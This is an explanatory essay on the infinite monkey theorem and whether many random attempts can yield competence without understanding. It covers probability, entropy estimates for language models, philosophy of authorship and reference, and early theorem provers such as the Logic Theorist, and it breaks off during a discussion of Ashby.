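# The infinite monkeys argument applied to AI: can many random attempts produce competence without understanding?

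## The typing-monkeys theorem and the argument built on it

According to the infinite monkey theorem, a result in probability theory, a monkey that strikes typewriter keys at random forever will almost surely (that is, with probability 1) type any given finite text, including the complete works of Shakespeare. The monkey stands for any process that produces symbols blindly.

The theorem comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because many AI systems also make a large number of attempts, most of them useless, from which someone or something picks a good one. A system may write thousands of candidate programs and submit only a few that pass a test. Some people argue that if enough random typing yields *Hamlet*, then enough attempts may yield a correct program or a proof, so we need not assume that the system understood what it was doing. Others use the same arithmetic to infer that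 a system that succeeds in a handful of attempts must have something the monkey lacks. Both inferences depend on numbers that the popular image leaves out, and on how the good attempts are selected, which the theorem does not address.

### The proof

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with some probability p greater than zero, and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not alter the chances of another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is therefore

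1 − (1 − p)^n.

Since 1 − p is less than 1, (1 − p)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the probability of success tends to 1. The proof works for any p above zero, however small.

Let E be the expected waiting time, counted in attempts up to and including the first success. The monkey always makes a first attempt. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails, and the monkey then needs E more on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. When p is small, 1/p attempts give about a 63% chance of success, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6 times as many.

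This applies to typing if the monkey's output is cut into separate blocks of L characters, where L is the length of the target. On a keyboard with K equally likely keys, each block independently matches the target with probability 1/K^L, and the theorem follows. The blocks miss any copy that straddles a boundary, so this calculation understates the monkey's chance of success. If copies at every position count, the expected wait is about K^L keystrokes. Scientific American's *The Mathematical Case for Monkeys Producing Shakespeare* uses the example of typing "banana" on 52 keys. There are 52^6, or 19,770,609,664, strings of that length, and ten billion random keystrokes have about a 40% chance of producing the word.

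Probability 1 is weaker than logical necessity. The monkey could type G forever, although the probability of that is zero. The probability that it types a given text reaches 1 only in the limit of infinitely many keystrokes.

### From Borel to the present

The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the typing monkeys in *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité* (1913), an article on statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains the behaviour of heat and gases by the averages of very many molecules. He imagined a million monkeys typing ten hours a day, whose output after a year would contain exact copies of the books in the world's richest libraries. In *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*, Kontoyiannis (2025) quotes the passage to illustrate the principle that whatever is possible will happen eventually, which is how most people now understand it.

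Borel brought the monkeys into the literature for nearly the opposite purpose, to illustrate what never happens. *Le calcul des probabilités et les sciences exactes* (Borel, 1929), a lecture for the 1928 congress of mathematicians in Bologna, considers water that turns to ice when placed on a fire. Physicists cannot rule this out absolutely and can only class it as extremely improbable. To convey how improbable, Borel compared it with millions of monkeys reproducing every book in every library. He granted that nobody can call that strictly impossible, but held that one should act as if it were certain not to happen.

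The underlying idea is much older. In his 1939 essay *La Biblioteca Total*, Borges traced it to Aristotle's remark that a tragedy and a comedy consist of the same letters, and to a dialogue by Cicero. One of Cicero's speakers attacks the doctrine that the world arose from chance collisions of atoms. He argues that anyone who believes this may as well believe that letters thrown on the ground could spell out the *Annals* of Ennius, a Latin epic, when chance could hardly produce a single verse. Borges followed the idea through Pascal and Swift to the German writer Kurd Lasswitz, who proposed a library of every possible combination of 25 symbols. Borges added that one immortal monkey would be enough to do the typing. The monkeys still appear in popular culture. Kontoyiannis notes that in the 2025 film *Superman*, the villain employs hundreds of them to write hostile comments about the hero.

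### A finite number of monkeys

*A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (Woodcock and Falletta, 2024) replaces the infinite supply of typing with a large finite one. It assumes a keyboard of 30 keys, so a text of L characters takes about 30^L keystrokes. Each typist is a chimpanzee that presses one key a second for a working life of a billion seconds, or a little over 30 years. The world's chimpanzee population stays at its present level of about 200,000 and types until the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains, assumed to be 10^100 years away.

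| Target text | Expected keystrokes | Chance in one chimpanzee's lifetime | Chance before the heat death |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 2.2 × 10^10 | about 5% | almost 1 |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 9.4 × 10^33 | 10^−25 | almost 1 |
| *Curious George* (about 1,800 words) | 10^15,155 | 10^−15,146 | 6.4 × 10^−15,043 |
| Shakespeare's works (about 885,000 words) | 10^7,448,366 | 10^−7,448,357 | 6.4 × 10^−7,448,254 |

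The last two columns of the bottom row hardly differ because every extra character in the target multiplies the work by 30, whereas extra chimpanzees only increase the supply of keystrokes in proportion to their number. The whole supply up to the heat death is about 6.4 × 10^112 keystrokes. With that many, a given text of 76 characters, about one line of print, is very likely to appear, but the chance for a text of 80 characters is only about four in a million. A million times as many chimpanzees would extend the likely length by roughly four characters.

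Woodcock and Falletta conclude that the infinite theorem is misleading in a finite universe. The theorem is still true, because it concerns unlimited attempts. The physicists Charles Kittel and Herbert Kroemer, whom Kontoyiannis quotes, made much the same point in their textbook when they wrote that the probability of *Hamlet* is "zero in any operational sense".

Sheer numbers of uniformly random keystrokes can account for a short word but not a page. The monkey has to hit one exact string, whereas many different texts may count as a working program or a valid proof, which raises p. But anyone who holds that an AI system succeeds through numbers must still mean that its attempts are already far better than the monkey's. Even typing that only follows the statistics of English has a large advantage. The size of that advantage depends on the language's entropy rate, which is the average number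 of bits of uncertainty per character.

### What has to be true for the theorem to apply

In this report, the generator is whatever produces the attempts, such as a monkey, a procedure that lists every possible proof, or a language model. The search space is the set of all outputs it could produce. The selector is whatever picks out the successful attempts, such as a reader, a suite of software tests, or a proof checker. An appeal to the theorem needs enough independent attempts, a non-zero chance of success on each, and a selector that can identify a success.

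Real monkeys' keystrokes are not independent. In 2002 researchers from the University of Plymouth left a keyboard with six macaques at Paignton Zoo for more than seven weeks and, as Scientific American recounts, got five pages that consisted almost entirely of the letter S. More typing of that kind adds few new attempts. The proof still works without full independence, as long as the chance of success after any run of failures never falls below some fixed positive number. If the chance stays positive but shrinks toward zero, success may not be certain. For example, if successive attempts succeed with probability 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of ever succeeding is exactly one half, even with infinitely many attempts.

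If an attempt has no chance of success, repeating it doesn't help. A typewriter without the letter E will never produce *Hamlet*, because the play is outside the search space. This matters when researchers test a system on a set of problems. They often report pass@k, also known as coverage, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct; pass@1 is the share solved in a single attempt. If every problem had the same nonzero p, coverage would follow the formula above and climb towards 100%. But if the system has no chance on half of the problems, coverage will never exceed 50%, however large k is.

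A generator will probably succeed within a small multiple of 1/p attempts, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Since p depends on both the generator and the task, we can't judge whether a million attempts is enough without knowing p. It is far more than enough for a generator that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, but far too few for one that succeeds once in 10^40.

The proof includes no selector to pick *Hamlet* out of the rest of the output. The theorem guarantees that the play occurs somewhere, even if nobody ever finds it, and it also guarantees a version in which the prince survives. Borges observed that the total library contains everything, but generations of readers could pass along its shelves without finding one tolerable page. The library can't guide them either, because it holds both the accurate catalogue and a demonstration that this catalogue is false.

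We can measure how much information the selector contributes. The word "bananas" should first appear around the 22-billionth keystroke. Writing a position of that size in a notation with 30 symbols takes about seven symbols, as many as the word has letters. In general, a text of L characters should first appear near keystroke 30^L, and writing that number takes about L symbols. Specifying where *Hamlet* begins in the monkey's output would therefore take about as much information as writing out the play. In the original story, then, the selector supplies essentially all of the information, and it can do so only because somebody already has a copy of Shakespeare.

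The selectors in AI systems often do not need the answer in advance. A proof checker, for example, can confirm that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones without having seen the proof before. Such a selector may give pass/fail feedback, which shows only whether an attempt succeeded, or graded feedback, which shows how close it came, so that the next attempt can build on it. Graded feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. A biochemistry textbook figure, Macmillan's *Typing-monkey analogy*, shows simulations in which a randomly typing monkey reaches a line of *Hamlet* because it keeps correct keystrokes. If a selector checks each keystroke and the monkey moves on only when it is right, each letter takes an average of 30 strokes on a 30-key keyboard. Typing "bananas" then takes an average of 210 strokes, compared with about 22 billion without feedback on each key.

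Selectors also make mistakes, and when correct attempts are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most of the attempts a selector passes are wrong. Suppose one attempt in a million is correct, and the selector passes every correct attempt but also one wrong attempt in a thousand. Then only about one in a thousand of the attempts it passes is correct. Making more attempts does not improve that proportion.

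### Three arguments from the monkeys

Competence here means reliably doing a task well, whatever produces the success. Comprehension, or understanding, means grasping why what one does works. Philosophers disagree about what this requires. Some look for conscious experience, others for an inner model of the subject matter, and others would settle for the ability to explain and adapt what one does. They also disagree on the more basic question of whether a text's origin matters at all. R. G. Collingwood argued in 1938 that art cannot come about by accident and that a random text differs from an intentional one even if the two match letter for letter. Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin held instead that a monkey's replica of *Don Quixote* would be as much an instance of the work as Cervantes' manuscript. Kontoyiannis connects Collingwood's view with present debates about art made by AI. Woodcock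 and Falletta set aside the question of whether origin matters, but remark that generative AI has made it pressing.

People draw three different conclusions from the monkeys, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

According to the argument from numbers, a system that succeeded because it made very many attempts does not understand. We can test the premise by comparing the system's success rate with the chance baseline, which is the rate that blind guessing would reach with the same number of attempts. If the system did far better, the number of attempts alone does not explain its success. Even if it does, the conclusion is too strong. A success that luck can explain is no evidence of understanding, but it is not evidence that understanding is absent either. For example, a locksmith who has forgotten a combination and tries every one still understands locks.

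(b) According to the argument from selection, many attempts together with a selector are enough for success, so competence needs no understanding. The best-known related thesis is Daniel Dennett's "competence without comprehension". The argument concerns what is possible, so a single clear case would establish it. But it is hard to find a case in which neither the selector nor the people who built it supply the understanding. The monkey that keeps correct keystrokes reaches its line of *Hamlet* quickly, but only because something that already has the line tells it which keystrokes are correct. It also matters whether the competence belongs to the monkey alone or to the monkey and the selector together. A monkey that once typed "bananas" is not competent at typing "bananas", although the monkey and a tireless reader together might produce the word on request.

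(c) The argument from improbability holds that blind attempts could not have succeeded, so the system has something more. Cicero's speaker reasoned this way, and the argument recurs whenever somebody points out that an AI system solved a hard problem in a few tries. Its first step is sound and easy to quantify, because n attempts that each succeed with probability p have at most an n × p chance of producing any success. When that product is tiny, one can safely reject blind chance, but the calculation does not show what the system has instead. It could be understanding, graded feedback, a generator shaped by the statistics of earlier human work, or a stored copy of the answer.

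## Typing Hamlet with random keys and with the statistics of English

Woodcock and Falletta's estimate of about 30^L keystrokes for a text of L characters assumes a monkey that strikes every key equally often. No AI system types like that. Kontoyiannis compares this monkey with an "educated" one, which still types at random but produces only statistically typical English. The comparison measures how much a generator gains from following the statistics of English, and how much of *Hamlet* is then left to chance.

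### Entropy rate and typical texts

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. An event of probability P carries −log2 P bits, so the toss of a fair coin carries one bit and a keystroke on a keyboard of 27 equally likely keys carries 4.75. English is much more predictable than random typing. After "q" a reader expects "u", and after "the United States of Ameri" almost any reader would expect "ca". The entropy rate h is the average uncertainty, in bits per character, about the next character when the preceding text is known. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the limit, as n grows, of the uncertainty about the next symbol given the n symbols before it.

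The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its characters, each given the ones before. Taking −log2 turns this product into a sum of L terms, which average about h in a long text. The sum is therefore about hL, and the text's probability is about 2^(−hL). Texts for which this holds are called typical. Together they account for almost all of the probability, and since each has a probability of about 2^(−hL), there must be about 2^(hL) of them. This is the Asymptotic Equipartition Property, which goes back to Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948.

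A biased coin behaves in the same way. If it lands heads 90% of the time, each toss carries about 0.47 bits. A thousand tosses have 2^1000 possible sequences, but about 900 of the tosses will be heads, and only around 2^470 sequences fit that description. Likewise, nearly all of the 27^L strings that a uniform typist might produce are gibberish that the educated monkey would never type. The educated monkey should need about 2^(hL) keystrokes, on average, to reach a given typical text.

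Nobody can calculate h from first principles, because nobody has the true probability distribution of English. Shannon estimated it in 1951 from letter and word frequencies and by asking people to guess the next letter, getting 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Later experimenters had people bet on the next character, which gave 1.29 to 1.9 bits, and a large repeat of the guessing game in 2019 gave 1.22. A language model can also provide an estimate. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a real text, and the average of −log2 of the probability it gave the actual continuation is an upper bound on the true uncertainty. Kontoyiannis uses 0.863 bits per character, which other researchers obtained with Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral.

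If a language model compresses a text of L characters to 0.863 bits per character, the probability that it would generate exactly that text without a prompt is 2^(−0.863L). The calculation for the educated monkey therefore describes, at least roughly, a real language model typing without a prompt.

### How long the educated monkey takes

Kontoyiannis assumes that both typists type nonstop at 52 words a minute, or 13/3 characters a second, on a keyboard with 26 lower-case letters and a space. The average wait for a text of L characters is then about 7.3 × 10^(1.43L − 9) years for the uniform typist and 7.3 × 10^(0.26L − 9) years for the educated one. The 1.43 is the base-10 logarithm of 27, the number of keys, and the 0.26 is the 0.863 bits converted to base 10.

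| Text | Characters | Uniform typist | Educated typist |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll be back" | 11 | 40.6 million years | 2.8 minutes |
| "To be or not to be" | 18 | 4.2 × 10^17 years | 3 hours 4 minutes |
| "Better three hours too soon than a minute too late" | 50 | 2.7 × 10^63 years | 73,000 years |
| *Hamlet* | about 162,600 | 10^232,784 years | 10^42,277 years |

The entries for short texts understate how long the educated monkey would take. Three hours of typing at this speed yields about 48,000 characters, so if the figure held for real English, a novel of 100,000 words would contain "to be or not to be" about ten times. The figure of 0.863 bits is the average information per character for a reader who has already seen a good stretch of the text. Without that context, the first few letters of a phrase take more bits, which matters a great deal in a phrase of 18 characters but is negligible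 in a text as long as *Hamlet*.

Even with that correction, knowledge of the language shrinks the search enormously. The educated monkey can reach a given text about five and a half times as long with the same amount of typing, because its text has 0.863 bits per character instead of 4.75. Woodcock and Falletta's chimpanzees would probably type a given line of print before the heat death of the universe, and educated chimpanzees a given short paragraph of about 430 characters.

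But *Hamlet* is much longer than a paragraph, and picking it out from all strings of its length takes about 773,000 bits. Using the statistics of English reduces this by about 633,000 bits, leaving about 140,000 bits, or 17.5 kilobytes, to specify *Hamlet* rather than another typical English text of that length. Without a selector, these bits have to come out right by chance, and each one doubles the expected wait. Kontoyiannis calls the waiting times for the play, with and without the statistics of English, "equally entirely hopeless".

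The conclusion does not depend on the exact value of h. With the lowest of the estimates above, 0.6 bits, the educated monkey needs about 10^29,000 years for *Hamlet*, and with the highest, 1.9 bits, about 10^93,000. A more serious problem is that English may not have a fixed entropy rate at all. Shannon thought that a reader's uncertainty levels off after about 100 letters, at a rate that *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) gives as 0.6 to 1.0 bits. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the bits needed per character with four open language models and found that on web text the number was still falling at 10,000 characters. If it keeps falling, the formula 2^(hL) with a constant h overstates the wait for a long book. Poetry needed more bits per character than web text or Wikipedia, and its rate seemed to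 level off, so the formula may overstate the wait less for *Hamlet*, which is mostly in verse. Even at a tenth of a bit per character, *Hamlet* would take about 10^4,900 keystrokes.

### Why a language model can answer questions anyway

The calculation applies to one particular text, fixed in advance and typed without a prompt. It does not imply that a language model, which also draws its words at random from a distribution, cannot answer a question.

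Suppose someone asks a model why the sea has tides. At 0.863 bits per character, any particular answer of 500 characters has a probability of about 10^−130, and the model might never write the same one twice. But an immense number of wordings would answer the question. There are about 2^431 typical texts of that length. If 2^421 of them were good answers, about one attempt in a thousand would succeed, even though each individual answer is so improbable. The p in the formula for repeated attempts is the combined probability of everything the selector would accept.

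One in a thousand is still much too pessimistic for a model that has been given the question. The educated monkey has to hit on the subject of tides by chance, whereas a prompt moves most of the probability onto texts about tides. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the preceding text grew longer, the model became almost certain of the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a growing share of cases. They did not see this near certainty at short range, where the rules of spelling and grammar have most of their effect.

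Memorised text is a further exception, and it may include *Hamlet* itself. The 2^(−hL) estimate treats the play as a typical piece of English, but a model trained on many copies of it may give it a far higher probability. If a model gave each correct next character a probability of 99.999%, it would reproduce the whole play without an error about one time in five. At 99.9% per character, the chance falls to about 10^−71. So reciting *Hamlet* from memory takes very little luck, but it isn't evidence of insight into the play.

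These differences affect the chance baseline. A single coherent paragraph is enough to rule out luck if the typist is uniform, but not if it is the educated monkey, which always types coherent English. Someone who argues from improbability that a language model must have "something more" therefore needs to show that it gets things *right* more often than fluent English would by accident. The phrase "the statistics of English" can also mislead by suggesting grammar alone. Kontoyiannis describes the educated monkey as typing correct grammar and syntax, but his figure for h comes from a model that also picks up facts and subject matter wherever they help it predict the next word, as they would after "the capital of Canada is".

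### Is an accidental *Hamlet* the play?

The calculation assumes that a play is a string of characters. Some philosophers deny this, so it is disputed whether a monkey that typed the full text would have produced *Hamlet*.

Collingwood's *The Principles of Art* (1938) discusses the monkey in a scornful footnote about the state of mind of a person who can identify Shakespeare's works with the letters printed in a book. Such a person, he writes, must think that an archaeologist who dug up a complete Shakespeare in Egypt 10,000 years from now, and could not read a word of English, would possess the plays. For Collingwood, to create something is to make it "consciously and voluntarily", though without a preconceived plan. A composer who makes up a tune has finished the work when the tune is complete in his head. The marks on paper are only a notation, with which other people can reconstruct the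 tune in their own heads if they listen or read intelligently. On this view, the monkey's typescript is not a notation of any work, because the monkey has not created one.

The archaeologist is a weaker example than Collingwood supposes, because that text had an author and lacks only a competent reader, while the monkey's typescript has plenty of competent readers but no author. The example does show that someone can own the marks without having the play, but it doesn't settle whether a reader who knows English could get the play from marks that nobody wrote. Collingwood's answer to that question rests on his definition of creation, and someone who rejects the definition has no reason to accept the answer.

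Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin reject it. They hold that a text is an inscription in a language, identified only by its letters, spaces and punctuation. Its meaning is a matter of interpretation, and the author does not have the final say. A Freudian reading of *Hamlet* could be correct even if Shakespeare could not have followed it. The monkeys are the extreme case, authors who could not follow any interpretation of what they typed. If they had typed the play before Shakespeare wrote it, Goodman and Elgin would count them as its authors.

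Meskin (2005), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers, distinguishes between a text and a literary work, which are conflated in the dispute. The monkeys would almost surely produce a text identical to Shakespeare's, but a text is not a literary work. If somebody else wrote a word-for-word duplicate of Dickens's *Bleak House*, it would not be *Bleak House*. Meskin doubts that the monkeys could produce any work of literature, because that takes intentions, which they lack. Stairs (2008), on the same site, compares a monkey's accidental sonnet to a scat singer's nonsense syllables that happen to sound like an insult in an audience member's native language. Stairs argues that the singer has not insulted anyone, because there was no relevant intention.

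Given this distinction, much of the disagreement is about a word. Both sides can agree that the typescript matches letter for letter and that the monkey meant nothing by it. They still differ on whether two identical texts can be different works. The usual test case is Borges's story *Pierre Menard, Author of the Quixote*, in which a modern writer sets out to compose pages that coincide exactly with Cervantes' without copying them. The philosopher David Lewis held that different acts of storytelling make different fictions, even when every word matches. Goodman and Elgin reply that Menard has produced a new interpretation of an old text. The question matters much more for literature, where we often want to know what somebody meant, than for a proof or a computer program, which is just as valid or functional if it came about by accident.

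### Ants, waves and language models

Two other thought experiments concern meaning rather than works of art. In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam concluded that the trail does not depict Churchill, because the ant has never heard of him. A year later, in the essay *Against Theory*, the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels described a walker who finds a stanza by Wordsworth in the sand and then sees a wave leave the next stanza below it. They argue that the walker must conclude either that some agent made the marks and meant something by them, or that the marks are an accident and only resemble words. *What if?*, a reply to a later essay by Michaels, notes that he has used the beach example in many texts since.

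Both cases seem to fit language models well, and critics of the models have used similar reasoning. A 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", which produce likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. As *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* points out, the "parrots" paper treats meaning as something separate from intention that needs intention to ground it. Knapp and Michaels, however, deny that the two can be separated. On their view, if nobody meant anything by a model's output, the output is not a text at all, not even a meaningless one.

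Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the ant is the wrong comparison for language models. Suppose that some ants trace out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that a student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke's only information about Peano comes from a short article that made this false claim. Gödel proved the result, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of someone else. Yet his message says something false about Peano, which is possible only if his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though Luke has never met him and could not tell him from Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the word's history connects it to Peano, because Luke picked it up from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano, whereas the ants belong to no such community.

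This is an application of externalism, the view that what a speaker's words refer to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. Putnam, himself one of its founders, observed that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to those who can. On this view, the strings in a language model's training data are words that people used to talk about things, and they have that history whether or not the model has any access to it. The common argument that a model has access only to strings of symbols, and that symbols alone cannot fix what they refer to, overlooks this history.

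Mandelkern and Linzen's argument depends on whether a language model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant sense. They offer only a presumption that it does, because it uses words much as other members do. To the objection that a speaker must *intend* to refer to Peano, they answer that if this means intending to speak of whoever fits one's beliefs, then Luke fails the test too, because the person who fits his beliefs is Gödel. They also leave open whether the model *itself*, as distinct from its words, refers to anything. Among other externalists, Butlin, whom they cite, grants reference to chatbots but not to plain language models. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), defend the view that AI systems' words refer, but think that we must first remove human-centred assumptions from the standard theories.

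If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the educated monkey's words can refer to things and the uniform monkey's cannot, although both type at random. When the uniform monkey types "Denmark", nothing connects the keystrokes with the country. The educated monkey types it because English speakers have written about Denmark. Each choice is still a matter of chance, but the probabilities come from how often, and in what contexts, people have used the word. The wave poem is a poor model of such a system for the same reason. A uniform typist would have about one chance in 10^165 of producing its first stanza on a given attempt, so anyone who found it on a beach would rightly refuse to believe it was an accident. A language model's training, by contrast, makes coherent sentences likely. Even if nobody intended them, they are not accidental in the way that the wave's are, and Knapp and Michaels's two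 options leave no obvious place for them.

*Texts Without Authors* classifies literary work by language models as "artificial text", a category it explains with a cluster of rocks that the wind has arranged to spell a verse of Shakespeare. Left alone, the cluster is an "illusory text", which only looks like a text. If an artist photographs the rocks and presents the words to an audience as a text, they become an artificial text, which has no author and counts as a text because a curator presented it as one. The paper cites *ReRites*, a set of poetry volumes that David Jhave Johnston arranged and edited from AI output. It argues that the person who writes the prompt is not the author, since that person composes none of the text and does not know beforehand what it will contain. When such a text has a definite meaning, the audience fixes it by working out what an ideal author with full command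 of the language would have meant.

The curator selects, so the proposal makes selection part of what turns marks into a text. A *Hamlet* buried in the monkey's output would be an illusory text until someone found it and presented it to readers. That seems right for the monkey but is less convincing for a language model that answers a question about tides, because the answer appears to mean something before any curator has chosen it. The paper also does not argue for its premise that language models have no intentions, which it takes from earlier philosophers, including John Searle and Ned Block. Whether a system that behaves in all the right ways could still lack intelligence is a separate dispute, but a reader who thinks that some models do have intentions will see no need for a class of texts without authors to cover their output.

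## Proving theorems by enumeration and by the Logic Theorist

A proof is valid however it was found, so logic was a convenient field for comparing blind generation with guided search. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made this comparison in *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine* (1957) and gave running times for both methods.

They took their problems from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The chapter's sixty-odd theorems are about how whole sentences combine. Theorem 2.02, for example, is "p implies (q implies p)", where p and q stand for any sentences. A proof starts from five axioms and applies a few rules. *Substitution* replaces a letter with an expression everywhere the letter occurs. *Replacement* swaps a connective for its definition, so that "A implies B" becomes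 "not-A or B", or the reverse. *Detachment* derives B from A and "A implies B".

### The British Museum algorithm

Newell, Shaw and Simon named the blind method the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys. Plus' *Outer space monkey business* quotes Arthur Eddington's 1928 version of the image, in which an army of monkeys might write "all the books in the British Museum".

The algorithm begins with the axioms, which count as one-step proofs of themselves. It then repeatedly derives everything that one more application of a rule can produce, discards duplicates, and checks whether the last line of each new proof is identical to the theorem. The generator thus lists proofs in order of length, the selector compares two strings, and the feedback is pass/fail.

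Enumeration is not random, so the infinite monkey theorem does not strictly apply. The guarantee is stronger, because the algorithm is certain to reach every theorem that has a proof, not just to reach it with probability 1. But its output comes in the same order whichever theorem one wants, so, like the monkey, it makes no use of the target. Being systematic only prevents it from trying the same thing twice. If one of N equally likely possibilities is correct, a random guesser needs N attempts on average and a systematic one about N/2, which is still far too many when N is very large. Taking short proofs first helps with theorems that have very short proofs, but the number of proofs grows roughly exponentially with their length.

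Six of the chapter's theorems appear among the first 1,000 proofs. Each of the six follows from a single axiom by simple substitutions and replacements. Newell, Shaw and Simon guessed that the algorithm might have to generate a hundred million proofs to reach the rest, and they estimated that the whole chapter would take hundreds of thousands of years. Much of that time would be spent checking for duplicates, because the algorithm compares each new expression with all the earlier ones. A hundred million expressions make about 5 × 10^15 pairs. Their computer, the JOHNNIAC, performed about 15,000 operations a second, so even one operation per pair would take more than 10,000 years.

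A modern program would use an index to find duplicates and could process a hundred million short expressions in minutes. The estimate therefore reflects the machines and bookkeeping of 1957 as well as the blindness of the search. But the number of proofs still grows exponentially with their length. If each extra step multiplies that number by ten, a computer a million times as fast can reach proofs only six steps longer in the same time.

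### How the Logic Theorist searches

Newell, Shaw and Simon completed the Logic Theorist in 1956, and many people call it the first AI program. It works backward from the theorem it has to prove. Their paper *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) describes its four methods. The substitution method looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that substitutions and replacements can turn into the target. The detachment method looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B is the target, and makes A the new problem. The two chaining methods apply when the target has the form "a implies c". One looks for a known theorem "a implies b" and makes "b implies c" the new problem, while the other looks for a known theorem "b implies c" and makes "a implies b" the new problem. The program keeps a list of these new problems and applies all its methods to them in turn.

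Suppose the target is "p implies p". The substitution method finds no theorem similar enough to start from. Detachment finds a theorem that can be rewritten as "p implies (p implies p)", so it would be enough to prove p. But p can't be proved, because it stands for any sentence, true or false. Later the program tries chaining and finds the theorem "p implies (p or p)". It now has to prove "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom, so the proof is complete.

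Within these methods, a matching process compares two expressions part by part and tries to make them identical. The Logic Theorist proves theorem 2.02 this way in 10 seconds, while the British Museum algorithm takes 158 seconds because it first has to produce everything that comes earlier in its list. The Logic Theorist compares the axiom "p implies (q or p)" with the target, "p implies (q implies p)". Both are implications with p on the left, but on the right the axiom has "or" where the target has "implies". Since "not-q or p" means the same as "q implies p", replacing q with not-q in the axiom removes the mismatch and completes the proof. The program does not have to try any of the endless other expressions it could substitute for q.

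For such a short proof the saving is only about sixteenfold, but these savings multiply as proofs get longer. Before it tries to match anything, the program filters its stock of theorems for similarity to the target, comparing the number of levels, distinct letters and places for letters in each expression. Newell and colleagues report that about a tenth of the theorems pass this filter. If a proof requires three choices from the stock, the filter cuts the number of combinations by a factor of about 1,000, as long as it doesn't throw out a theorem the proof needs.

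The Logic Theorist was given the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order and proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose sharply with each additional step in a proof, perhaps exponentially, so the program had reduced the combinatorial explosion but not eliminated it. It also found a shorter proof of theorem 2.85 than Whitehead and Russell's.

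The order of the theorems contributed a good deal to this record, because Whitehead and Russell had arranged the chapter so that later results build on earlier ones, and the program stored each theorem it proved for later use. With the earlier theorems in memory, it proved theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds. With only the axioms and theorem 2.03, it needed three steps and 15 minutes, and with the axioms alone it failed. Having more theorems available could also slow the program down. It proved theorem 2.48 in 15 minutes with only the axioms and theorem 2.16, but took 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems, because they led to so many unsuccessful lines of search.

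The Logic Theorist is faster, but it lacks the British Museum algorithm's guarantee of eventually proving everything provable. It may stop before it finds a proof, or never search where the proof is. Newell, Shaw and Simon used the word "heuristic" for a method like this, which often shortens the search but may fail.

In 1958 Newell and colleagues knew of no completely specified alternative to blind search other than the Logic Theorist. Two years later the logician Hao Wang described one in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*. His program proved more than 200 theorems from the first five chapters of *Principia* in under three minutes of computing, on a faster machine than the Logic Theorist's. Wang used different rules of proof, which take a formula apart one connective at a time until its validity is obvious, so the program needs no guesswork. The theorems were therefore hard to reach only when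 searching among proofs of the *Principia* kind, and a system that beats enumeration by a factor of millions may simply have a better procedure.

### Two safes

Newell, Shaw and Simon explained the advantage of heuristics using the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with ten settings, and so 10^10 combinations. If the lock gives no sign until all ten dials are right, a burglar trying combinations will need about five billion trials on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can work on one dial at a time, at about five trials each, and open the safe in about 50 trials.

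A failed trial on the silent safe rules out one combination, because the feedback is pass/fail. The clicking safe gives graded feedback, so a wrong setting of the first dial rules out the billion combinations that contain it. The clicks reduce the burglar's work from roughly the product of the work on the separate dials to the sum. The same arithmetic explains how a monkey that keeps its correct keystrokes can type a line of *Hamlet*, and it also appears in arguments about cumulative selection in evolution.

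The monkey's selector needs a copy of the line, whereas the Logic Theorist's matching process needs only the statement of the theorem, which is part of the problem, and not its proof. Its clicks are therefore easy to get, but they can be false, because an expression may resemble the target and still lead nowhere, as the detour through "prove p" did.

Graded feedback is also useless without a way to act on it. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky points out that a device that can only identify the better of two attempts is no improvement over exhaustive search. The searcher also needs a way to generate new attempts that resemble the better one in the respects that matter. This is easy with the clicking safe, because a dial stays correct while the burglar turns the next. Minsky thought that difficult problems usually suffer from what he called the "mesa phenomenon",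 in which most small changes make no difference and the rest make a very large one. A searcher who makes only small changes can therefore try many of them without learning anything.

### Friedberg's learning machine

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had put more trust in chance. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), he treated intelligence as the power to select appropriately. He reasoned that a random source will eventually produce the answer to a problem, so the task is to build a good selector. He hoped that a machine could amplify its designer's power of selection much as an engine amplifies muscle power. Minsky praised Ashby's discussion of search, but thought his notion of "ultrastability" meant little more than that a machine keeps searching until something stops it.

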